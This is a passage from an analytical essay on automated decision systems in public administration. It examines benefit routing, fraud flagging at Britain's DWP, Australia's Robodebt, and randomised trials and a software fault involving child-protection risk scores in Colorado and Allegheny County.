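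A system may also treat an unusual case as clear because nobody could enter the fact that makes it unusual. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied consumer lending in Germany through a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts. The banks' rule-based systems show a green light for approval, a red light for rejection and a yellow light for unclear cases, which go to a risk analyst. One adviser described a man whose severance pay would easily last the ten months until his pension began. The data showed no income, so the system would have rejected him without flagging the case as unclear. Bank staff can take such a case out of the automated process, but a person applying online may have no box in which to explain it. Benefit offices can't choose their claimants as lenders choose customers, but they also use forms. A form could miss the van driver's failed operation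 in the same way, so an authority also needs a way for a claimant, a doctor or an official to take a claim out of the automated process when the system treats it as clear.

Routing also changes the officials' work. Their 3 per cent error rate probably comes from a time when they handled every kind of claim. Once the system keeps the easy claims, officials see only the difficult ones and make more mistakes. If their error rate rises to 9 per cent, a decision by an official costs €220, and leaving the 8 per cent claims with the system would have been cheaper. Difficult claims also take longer, so a review may cost more than €40. Officials who stop seeing ordinary claims may also lose their sense of what an unusual one looks like. An authority therefore has to measure its officials' error rate on the claims in the queue.

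### Which official gets the hard cases

The rule treats officials as interchangeable, but managers know they are not. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested how much that knowledge matters in a field experiment with OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts establish whether firms have broken environmental rules and propose fines. After notifying a firm of the charges, the agency has nine months to finish the case, which it can extend once by three months. If it misses the deadline, it must shelve the case.

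In 2023 OEFA built an algorithm to assign cases to analysts based on the cases' complexity, their deadlines and the number of days each stage should take, while balancing the analysts' workloads. In an experiment covering 1,405 cases, 56 randomly selected analysts received the cases the algorithm had assigned to them. The agency erased the algorithm's lists for the other 39 analysts and had managers distribute those cases as they saw fit.

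The managers' group finished 44.1 per cent of its cases by the end of the year, compared with 37.8 per cent for the algorithm's group. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered the completion rate by about 5 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Without those adjustments, the estimate is about 4 points and could easily be due to chance. They found no clear difference in fines or appeals.

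Their explanation is that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned cases, a case on an experienced analyst's list was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on another analyst's. With the algorithm, the difference was 3 points. The delays were also concentrated in complex cases, although another test in the same paper found no significant difference by complexity. The algorithm could hardly have matched analysts to cases, because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts.

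The managers may have had an advantage, since the experiment left them fewer analysts to consider than usual. The agency also suggested completion dates for some cases, again chosen at random. These dates raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. So a tool that informs managers may work better than one that replaces them. The experiment didn't test a compromise in which the algorithm proposes a list and the manager can change it.

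### What a fraud flag hands to the official

Systems that look for fraud usually select cases differently, by ranking claimants by risk and flagging those at the top. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 5,000 people, including 600 of the 1,000 who are committing fraud. This is a good system, because a flagged claimant is 12 times as likely to be committing fraud as one picked at random. But only 12 per cent of the flags are right, so an official who opens a flagged file should expect to find an honest claimant 88 times out of 100.

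The flag is therefore a reason to check a case, but very little reason to conclude that the claimant committed fraud. Because so many flagged claimants are honest, even careful officials will penalise some innocent people. If officials recognise 90 per cent of the frauds and mistakenly find fraud in 5 per cent of the honest cases, they will penalise 540 guilty people and 220 innocent ones, so 29 per cent of those penalised will be innocent. Another 400 frauds are among the 95,000 claimants whose files nobody opens.

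The harm may also fall unevenly. Suppose that half the claimants are under 35, that both halves commit fraud equally often, and that the system flags older people more readily:

| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds | 500 | 500 |
| People flagged | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Frauds among them | 300 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 9% |
| Honest people flagged | 1,200 | 3,200 |
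| Honest people penalised after review | 60 | 160 |

The officials in this example treat every file alike and mistakenly penalise 5 per cent of the honest people they review in each group. Yet an honest older claimant is more than two and a half times as likely to lose money as an honest younger one, solely because honest older claimants are more likely to be sent for review. An audit of the officials' decisions would find nothing wrong.

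In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale use the term *multi-stage profiling* for such sequences, in which several automated and manual steps together produce an outcome. They point out that a process may have adequate human input in general while some people receive a purely automated result, and that an early step can rule out an outcome before any official is involved. An authority might have officials read every complete claim with care while its software rejects claims with a missing form. It could truthfully report that officials decide most claims, but the software would still reject the van driver's claim if her surgeon's form was late. Binns and Veale doubt that courts can clearly settle which step counts as the decision in law.

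Officials who review only refusals miss errors in the cases the system approves. This arrangement makes sense where wrongful refusals are the more serious error, but in the example from the previous section, it meant officials could not find any of the system's 70 wrongful payments. Some of the missed errors hurt claimants. If the system grants someone €400 a month instead of €500, no official checks the amount, and someone who was paid wrongly may have to repay the money years later.

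### Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to select cases for several years. Its model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. An advance is an early payment to a new claimant who is waiting for the first regular one. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

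According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, employees who check the selected requests see no risk rating and don't know that the model sent them. DWP also mixes high-risk requests with a control group, which prevents the score from swaying employees and shows how often checks would find something without the model. A minister stated in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* that the model is about three times better than the control group at identifying high-risk advances. Most of the model's referrals could still be genuine, as would be the case for about 85 per cent of them if 5 per cent of control requests were fraudulent.

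In a letter to MPs, DWP estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. Whether the model was worth using depends on how many genuine requests staff had to check to find those 7,000, and how long the people who made those genuine requests waited for money.

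DWP has also looked for unequal treatment, and a February 2024 analysis found significant differences in referrals and outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. These differences do not prove unfairness, because one group might make more false requests. The age figures in a later assessment are harder to excuse. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be right, which is the pattern in the table above. DWP acknowledged that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and age was the only protected characteristic for which it had enough data to measure the potential for discrimination fully.

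Removing a characteristic from the data doesn't rule out unequal treatment either. In August 2026 the IMA, a body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, accepted DWP's assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The model could still treat people of different nationalities unequally if it uses other facts about claimants that vary with nationality.

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the right amount. *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), from DWP, reports more than a million claims reviewed since 2022. According to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), a minister told Parliament in December 2024 that algorithmic risk scoring played no part in choosing claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 DWP was testing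 an AI model to identify claims for review, and that DWP said staff would make all the decisions.

A month earlier, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP had given the narrower assurance that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy, although the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice charity, notes that it can also uncover fraud.

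The promise that staff will decide applies only after cases have been selected. Where a score determines which cases staff review, it also determines who is exposed to an official's mistake. The campaign group Foxglove was somewhat reassured by a similar arrangement, described in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. After investigating a DWP fraud algorithm for three years, it learned that caseworkers received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without seeing the scores, and concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. That may well be true once a caseworker has the file.

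The review can also burden claimants. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told the Big Issue that review teams suspend some people's Universal Credit for months. The new model should also have to outperform the existing selection method, which is harder than outperforming random selection. According to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, DWP had already expected about 30 per cent of reviewed claims to be incorrect.

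### Review only on request

An authority can avoid selecting cases by letting the system act and having officials look only when someone objects. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2015 and 2019, took this approach to recovering overpaid benefits. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

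A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefit. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

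Some people did object and win. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. These reviews, made at individuals' request, identified the fault but could not stop it, because the department did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that stage. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, while the software kept making the same error for others. The government did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, and a Royal Commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

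South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, worth R370 (about US$23) a month, is for people with no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how automated checks of bank accounts and government databases decided who qualified. The software could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Applications and appeals were both online only, so people who struggled to apply would also struggle to appeal. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. New regulations came in that year, so not everyone who dropped out can have been wrongly refused. But in January 2025 the High Court found parts of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the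 case was about to go before the Supreme Court of Appeal.

People who could win a review often don't ask for one. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The van driver has to find out that she can object, collect new certificates while in pain, and face an authority that has already told her she is fit for work. Claimants with the least money, health or command of the language tend to find this hardest, and they may have the most to lose from a refusal.

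Complaints are a poor measure of error. Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Twenty of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, as do ten of the others, and officials correct 18 of the wrong decisions. The authority then records objections to 3 per cent of refusals and reversals of 1.8 per cent. A minister could quote either figure as a sign that the system works well, although 10 per cent of refusals were wrong and 82 of the wrongly refused claimants are still without their benefit.

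The people affected seem to care when an official looks at their case. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* tested this with a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes. Many thought AI would be good at sorting through reports, but they expected a civil servant to correct its mistakes and hear the owner's side. One pointed out that a database might contain an old licence.

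The researchers then showed 223 people online a scenario in which either AI alone sent the owner a warning letter, or a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and made the decision. Participants rated the civil servant with AI higher on ability, benevolence and integrity than AI alone, and those who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to see the process as fairer. Whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference by itself. The average benevolence rating was still negative with the civil servant, at −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for AI alone.

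Two earlier experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between AI alone and AI with a person. The person supervised every decision in one experiment and checked only the AI's low-confidence decisions in the other. The researchers suggest that people may value an official who makes the decision more than one who monitors a machine, but they also measured perceptions differently from the earlier studies, which could explain the contrast. If people do value officials who decide more than those who monitor, an authority could follow the routing rule, save money and make fewer errors, and still gain little trust from claimants whose cases the system decided.

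## What officials add to a risk score

An official can improve on a risk score only by using information the score leaves out, such as the van driver's failed operation. The best evidence on how officials do this comes from child protection in the United States, where agencies have tried risk scores on real cases and researchers have followed the children afterwards.

These cases begin with a referral, a call in which a teacher, doctor, police officer or relative reports suspected abuse or neglect. The agency cannot visit every family, so it decides whether to send an investigator. If it does not investigate a serious case, a child stays in danger, but an investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

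### What the score leaves out

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a large Colorado county where a score from 1 to 20 ranks children by how likely the agency is to place them in foster care within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues trained the model on about 500,000 past records. The model uses several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power comes from a household's earlier contact with child protection. In a random pair of children, one who later entered foster care and one who did not, the child who entered care has the higher score about 76 per cent of the time.

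The model does not use what the caller says, because the text of hotline calls never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. The score may therefore be low when a teacher reports a fresh burn on a child whose family has no record, and high when a family has a long record but the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

Suppose 100 children have a score of 15, which in this county means that about 14 of them will enter foster care. Callers describe a recent injury to 20 of the 100, including 10 of the 14 who will enter care. Although all 100 have the same score, a team that hears the calls can separate these 20 children, half of whom will enter care, from the other 80, of whom only 4 will.

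Caseworkers also know things about households that no database holds. Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors found many examples in transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, another part of Colorado that uses a similar score. Caseworkers considered whether the caller was trustworthy, which adult the child was living with and whether the family was already getting help. In one case they thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. Such knowledge can also mislead. The caseworkers repeatedly doubted what young children said, and the transcripts cannot show whether those doubts were justified.

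Officials may also have aims that the score does not reflect. A score can predict harm without predicting how much an investigation would reduce it. Suppose one child has a 30 per cent chance of serious injury, but a social worker already visits her family every week, so an investigation would lower the chance only to 28 per cent. Another child has a 12 per cent chance, which an investigation would lower to 4 per cent. If there is time for only one investigation, choosing the child at lower risk prevents more harm. Such cases are realistic, since of the children with the highest score, 30 per cent had already been investigated by the agency in the year before their referral. Officials must also follow the law, which in Colorado requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the family's history, and does not allow one where the allegation falls short of the legal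 definition of abuse or neglect.

### The Colorado trial

From November 2020 to March 2022, three or four teams of about five caseworkers met each weekday morning to decide on new referrals. Someone read out the report of the call, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed a score for each child, with the highest most prominent, but only for a randomly chosen group of households. A household that was reported again stayed in its original group. The team then discussed the referral until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged caseworkers to look at the score but did not require it, and the teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

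The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Grimon and Mills left out about a third of the children who received a first score during the trial, for example because a sibling was already taking part or because a software fault had overwritten the household's group. They tracked what happened to the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Estimated change with the score | p-value |
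|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. None of the six is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so no single row is convincing, but all six estimates suggest less harm with the score. When Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into one index of harm, with equal weights, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the others. The share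 of children in the worst 1 per cent fell by about 60 per cent with the score, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

The trial became known for the larger figure in the first version of the paper, in which Grimon and Mills reported that injuries had fallen by 29 per cent. That estimate used only the 3,431 children with referrals in the trial's first year, for whom there were at least eight months of hospital records. Their pre-registered plan did not mention this restriction, and the revised paper uses all 4,681 children. The revised estimate of 21 per cent may be too low, because some children joined shortly before the trial ended and every team gained access to every score. It is still the safer figure, because a restriction that researchers add later can make an effect look larger than it is.

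### What hospital records can show

Doctors rarely record maltreatment as a diagnosis, and studies have found that they miss much of it. The broader measures in the table catch more cases but also include many visits with innocent causes, such as a broken arm from a bicycle fall or an asthma attack unrelated to neglect. Because the groups were random, innocent visits should have been about equally common in both at the start. The difference between the groups is therefore evidence that using the score prevented some harm, but some of that harm may not have been maltreatment. For example, an investigator can prevent accidental injuries by persuading parents to fit a stair gate.

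These records exclude harm that never leads to a hospital visit, including much emotional abuse. A neglected child whom nobody takes to a doctor looks healthy in the data. If the score had made parents avoid hospitals, the results would have looked like an improvement. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in total hospital visits or in lower-priority ones, which makes this explanation less likely. The records also don't measure how much distress an investigation caused a family.

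Their main advantage is that the child protection agency does not produce them. The agency's own records showed no clear change in new referrals or in removals to foster care, but the trial was too small to rule out a change in removals. It had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent change.

### How the teams' choices changed

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of children, whether or not they saw a score. Seeing the score did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores either. If the score prevented harm, it must have done so mainly by changing which children the teams chose within each level of risk.

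There is some direct evidence of this. Children whose teams had the score and children whose teams did not faced the same dangers on average before the teams decided. If the score helped teams recognise families that did not need a visit, the children they decided not to investigate should have come to less harm. Those children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators, who did not routinely see the score themselves, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent when teams did not.

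This is surprising, because the teams could already look up nearly all the records that the score summarised. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved caseworkers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on interpreting the new call in light of that history.

To test this, they analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. Notes written with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). A statistical model could also predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score, but only slightly better than chance.

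The notes are weak evidence that teams turned to information the score lacked. Custody is such information, but the list of words about time includes "history" and "previous", which refer to the same past that the score summarises. In the first version, Grimon and Mills explained that after two broader searches of the notes found no pattern, they grouped words according to their own theory of how the score might help. A note also records only what one caseworker chose to type, not everything the team discussed.

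Harm fell in difficult cases, meaning those where the notes contained signs of uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. It hardly changed in other cases. This fits the idea that caseworkers used the attention they had saved on the cases that needed it. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that any number on the screen might have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

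### Whether the teams did better than the score

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it can show augmentation. It cannot test complementarity directly because it had no group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, which the law would not have allowed. Grimon and Mills therefore devised a hypothetical rule under which the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores would be investigated, and applied it to the children whose teams had seen no score.

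| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Outcome unknown; assume the child would have been no worse off |
| Team did not investigate | Outcome unknown; try a range of benefits from an investigation | Outcome known |

The top right cell assumes that every investigation the rule would have skipped was unnecessary, which favours the rule. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule if an investigation lowers a child's harm index by less than one standard deviation, and about equally well if the benefit is larger. Smaller benefits are more realistic, since one standard deviation is about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and the rest. But the teams' advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

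The teams probably did at least as well as this rule, but the trial does not establish complementarity, although the paper's abstract claims it does. The rule is also a weak benchmark because it ignores the call. This is partly because the agency deliberately limited the model's information so that caseworkers would remain responsible for the rest. A system that also analysed the call, or one that predicted the benefit of an investigation, might do better. Officials may lose their advantage once a system has the call, which is the most important document in the case.

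A more modest alternative would be to require an investigation of every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score and about 0.1 above when they had (p = 0.07 for the difference). Even without such a rule, teams that saw the score seem to have found most of the high-scoring children who were in danger. By the estimate in the first version of the paper, the rule would have increased total investigations by about a fifth.

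### Differences between groups of children

Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had significantly worse hospital outcomes than other children. The gap for Black children was large but uncertain. With the score, all four gaps were an estimated 50 to 80 per cent smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. The paper's first version reported that the reductions were highly significant when taken together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error.

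The score may also have changed which children the teams investigated. Among children with below-average scores, teams that couldn't see the scores investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams that could see the scores investigated the two groups at similar rates. This is a large change, but the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared.

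The imagined rule would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did. This estimate is firmer than the one for harm because it requires only sorting children by score. It is harder to say whether investigating fewer of these children was an improvement, since both groups were also more likely to come to harm. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have protected them better, but that conclusion depends on the same assumptions as before.

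### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published a randomised trial of the similar score in Douglas County in 2025. According to a later transcript study by Wildeman and co-authors, caseworkers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no less likely to close low-risk ones. The trial could not show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills attribute this partly to the pandemic and partly to the way the trial assigned the score to teams on particular days. A family reported three times might go once to a team with the score and twice to teams without it, which blurred any difference in the children's later outcomes.

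The transcripts cover 207 referrals from 41 of those meetings, and the team had the score in only some of them. Caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on each referral. They discussed the family's history and the call, reached an assessment, and then looked at the score if they had it.

Caseworkers accepted a low or high score if it matched their own assessment. The researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its assessment. Scores in the middle frustrated caseworkers, who could only investigate or not investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster care for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the score itself. They could have used the percentages to agree on how much risk called for an investigation, but the transcripts contain no sign that they did.

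When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually dismissed it by arguing that it gave too much weight to old events or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked the context of the case. Sometimes they were clearly right, because the model did not use the current call. But they did not always know what the model used, and sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score when the model had no such data. A real gap in the score can therefore be a good reason to depart from it or an excuse to ignore it, and the study had no data on outcomes to show which was the case.

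A high score changed a decision only twice, both times by making caseworkers return to a doubt that was already in the file. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, a team had closed an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency was already handling another referral about the same child. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues on the open case and proposed combining the two referrals.

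### Why similar tools had different effects

In the Douglas County referrals, the score was not significantly linked to the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). The score may still have been useful, since investigation rates also barely varied with the score in Grimon and Mills's larger Colorado trial, which found better outcomes for children. Timing may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Teams in the larger trial saw the score after hearing the call but before their main discussion. In Douglas County, they saw it after they had reached an assessment, so using it meant admitting a mistake. Caseworkers in the larger trial also seem to have understood better what went into the score. No study has varied either factor, and some of the difference could be chance.

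A score's effects may also fade over time. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied another county where, for technical reasons, teams could see a score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Their data cover about 130,000 observations of people in referrals from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive type of investigation. Their decisions on higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded after the first months. A trial of about a year could therefore overstate a score's long-run effects, although the benefits in the Colorado trial showed no clear decline before its last few months. Vaithianathan develops such tools and so has an interest in the question, which makes the modest findings more credible.

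A score may also be more useful for some decisions than others. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. A ranking by risk is close to what a supervisor needs to choose cases for scrutiny, but a team deciding about a call must first establish whether it describes something the law allows the agency to investigate, which the score cannot show.

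### Wider effects in 121 counties

Single-county trials cannot show what happens when many agencies adopt risk-scoring tools. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) compared more than a million investigations before and after 121 counties in eight states introduced the tools. These counties used them during investigations, when officials decide whether maltreatment took place. In 116 of the counties, the software flagged children with more than a 50 per cent predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year. A flag usually led the caseworker to look again at the evidence and a supervisor to review the file.

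After the tools were introduced, the share of investigations in which officials confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4 per cent of the usual rate. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children, 1.2 points for Hispanic children and 0.5 points for white children. The fall for white children was not statistically significant, but the difference between it and the fall for Black children could also be due to chance. Among the tenth of children at highest risk, who more often came from families on public assistance, the confirmation rate rose by 2.1 points. Eiermann estimated these risk levels without access to the scores that officials saw. The estimates for the ten risk groups also average out to a small rise, which does not fit well with the overall fall.

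The tools did not achieve one of their main aims, preventing repeated maltreatment. Confirmations of further maltreatment within a year rose by 1.3 points. Eiermann advises caution about attributing the rise to the tools, because a test with false adoption dates cast doubt on that link and the study had no comparison group of counties without the tools. A confirmation is also an official's judgement, so the rise could mean that more children came to harm or that officials noticed more of the harm. The agencies' own records cannot separate the two.

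## How officials respond when the score is wrong

In the Colorado trials, the score worked as intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault showed staff wrong scores for real children. Researchers could not ethically have done this on purpose to test whether staff would notice, but the county let them study the results.

### From the call to the decision

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so the tool can affect only the other referrals, most of which concern neglect. A call worker records the caller's report and can look up the family in a county database of earlier referrals, criminal cases, use of public benefits and other dealings with public services. The worker then runs the tool, which uses the same database.

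The first version of the tool used two models, each of which scored every child in the referral from 1 to 20. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The worker saw only the highest score. In an example from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), one child scores 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, a second child scores 10 and 3, and the screen shows 15.

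The worker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the decision. If any child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Despite the label, the county can close the referral if a supervisor approves. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors approved this for 21 per cent of flagged children.

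### The fault

For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries returned zero when they should have returned a higher number. If a mother had four earlier referrals, the models might calculate her child's score as if she had none. The worker would see a score that was too low, although the county database still listed all four referrals. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that call workers did not know about the fault. They say it lasted until February 2019, but Cheng and colleagues date the last faulty scores to December 2017.

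De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some cases and not for others. For each referral, they had the score shown on the worker's screen and the correct score, which they obtained later. Suppose two families had displayed scores of 12, but the correct score for one of them was 17. Workers who followed the displayed score would treat the two families alike, while workers who relied on other information would more often investigate the family with the correct score of 17.

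The same researchers kept the title for a longer paper in 2022. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months in which workers had a choice. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent of them, too high in 24 per cent and exactly right in only 22 per cent. Most errors were small, but even a small error could remove a flag:

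| Referrals | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two thirds of the flags that should have appeared and produced only 41 false ones. It is therefore much better evidence of whether workers overlook danger when a score is too low than of whether they investigate needlessly when it is too high.

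### What workers did with wrong scores

When the displayed score was too low, workers often investigated anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case and provide services, compared with 15 per cent in the second. The investigators who assessed the families worked in other offices and did not see the score (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*), so a low score could not have influenced them directly.

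Fogliato and colleagues found that when a referral should have had a flag, workers were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared. In the 2020 analysis, this was true even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the county investigated 57 per cent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. This difference is uncertain. The two papers select their cases slightly differently, but if the 57 per cent is based on about 40 referrals, it could easily be off by 15 percentage points either way.

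The longer paper compares wrongly flagged referrals with similar unflagged ones, which is a better test of whether a false flag causes needless investigations. Workers were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged referrals (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01). Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues think this hints at automation bias. A worker who wanted to close a flagged referral had to persuade a supervisor, so some may have gone along with a flag they doubted because it was easier.

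Workers may also find it easier to spot a score that is too low than one that is too high. If a score is too low because the models missed four earlier referrals, the worker can find those referrals in the database, but there may be no document that shows why a score is too high. Cheng and Chouldechova add that staff may prefer a needless investigation to a missed case of maltreatment. In their analysis of 14,475 referrals, workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct, after adjusting for the allegations and the people involved. When it was too high, they were only about 4 points less likely to investigate.

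### What the fault cannot show

The fault replaced real entries with zeros, so it mostly affected families with something on record. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case. They also found that, among referrals with the same correct score, workers investigated those whose displayed score was too low more often than those whose displayed score was correct. A misleadingly low score should, if anything, have made them investigate less. Investigations of these families also led to services more often, so the families were probably in more serious trouble than even their correct scores indicated.

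The results also do not show that workers recognised the scores as wrong. Workers could read the records that the models had failed to count, and they knew what the caller had said. If a family with four earlier referrals scored 12, a worker could have investigated because the score seemed too low, or because of the referrals alone, ignoring the score. The decision would look the same in the data, but the worker would have corrected the tool only in the first case.

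Workers still paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77 per cent of referrals whose correct scores called for a flag, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent. But workers never saw a flag for most referrals in the first group. Fogliato and colleagues point out that many of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, an effect that would not depend on the displayed score being correct.

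The fault was also relatively easy for officials to overcome, because the system had miscalculated the score from correct records. If a benefits system fails to count the van driver's specialist report, an official can still read it in her file. But if a clerk has filed the report under another patient's name, the official won't find it there either. The Allegheny results provide little evidence about errors in the records themselves.

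Many of the workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who had always used a score would have been as good at reading the raw records. They also note that the screen did not show which facts had gone into the score. A list of those facts might have exposed the fault, because workers would have seen a zero beside a family with a long history. But workers with such a list might also have thought they no longer needed to open the records.

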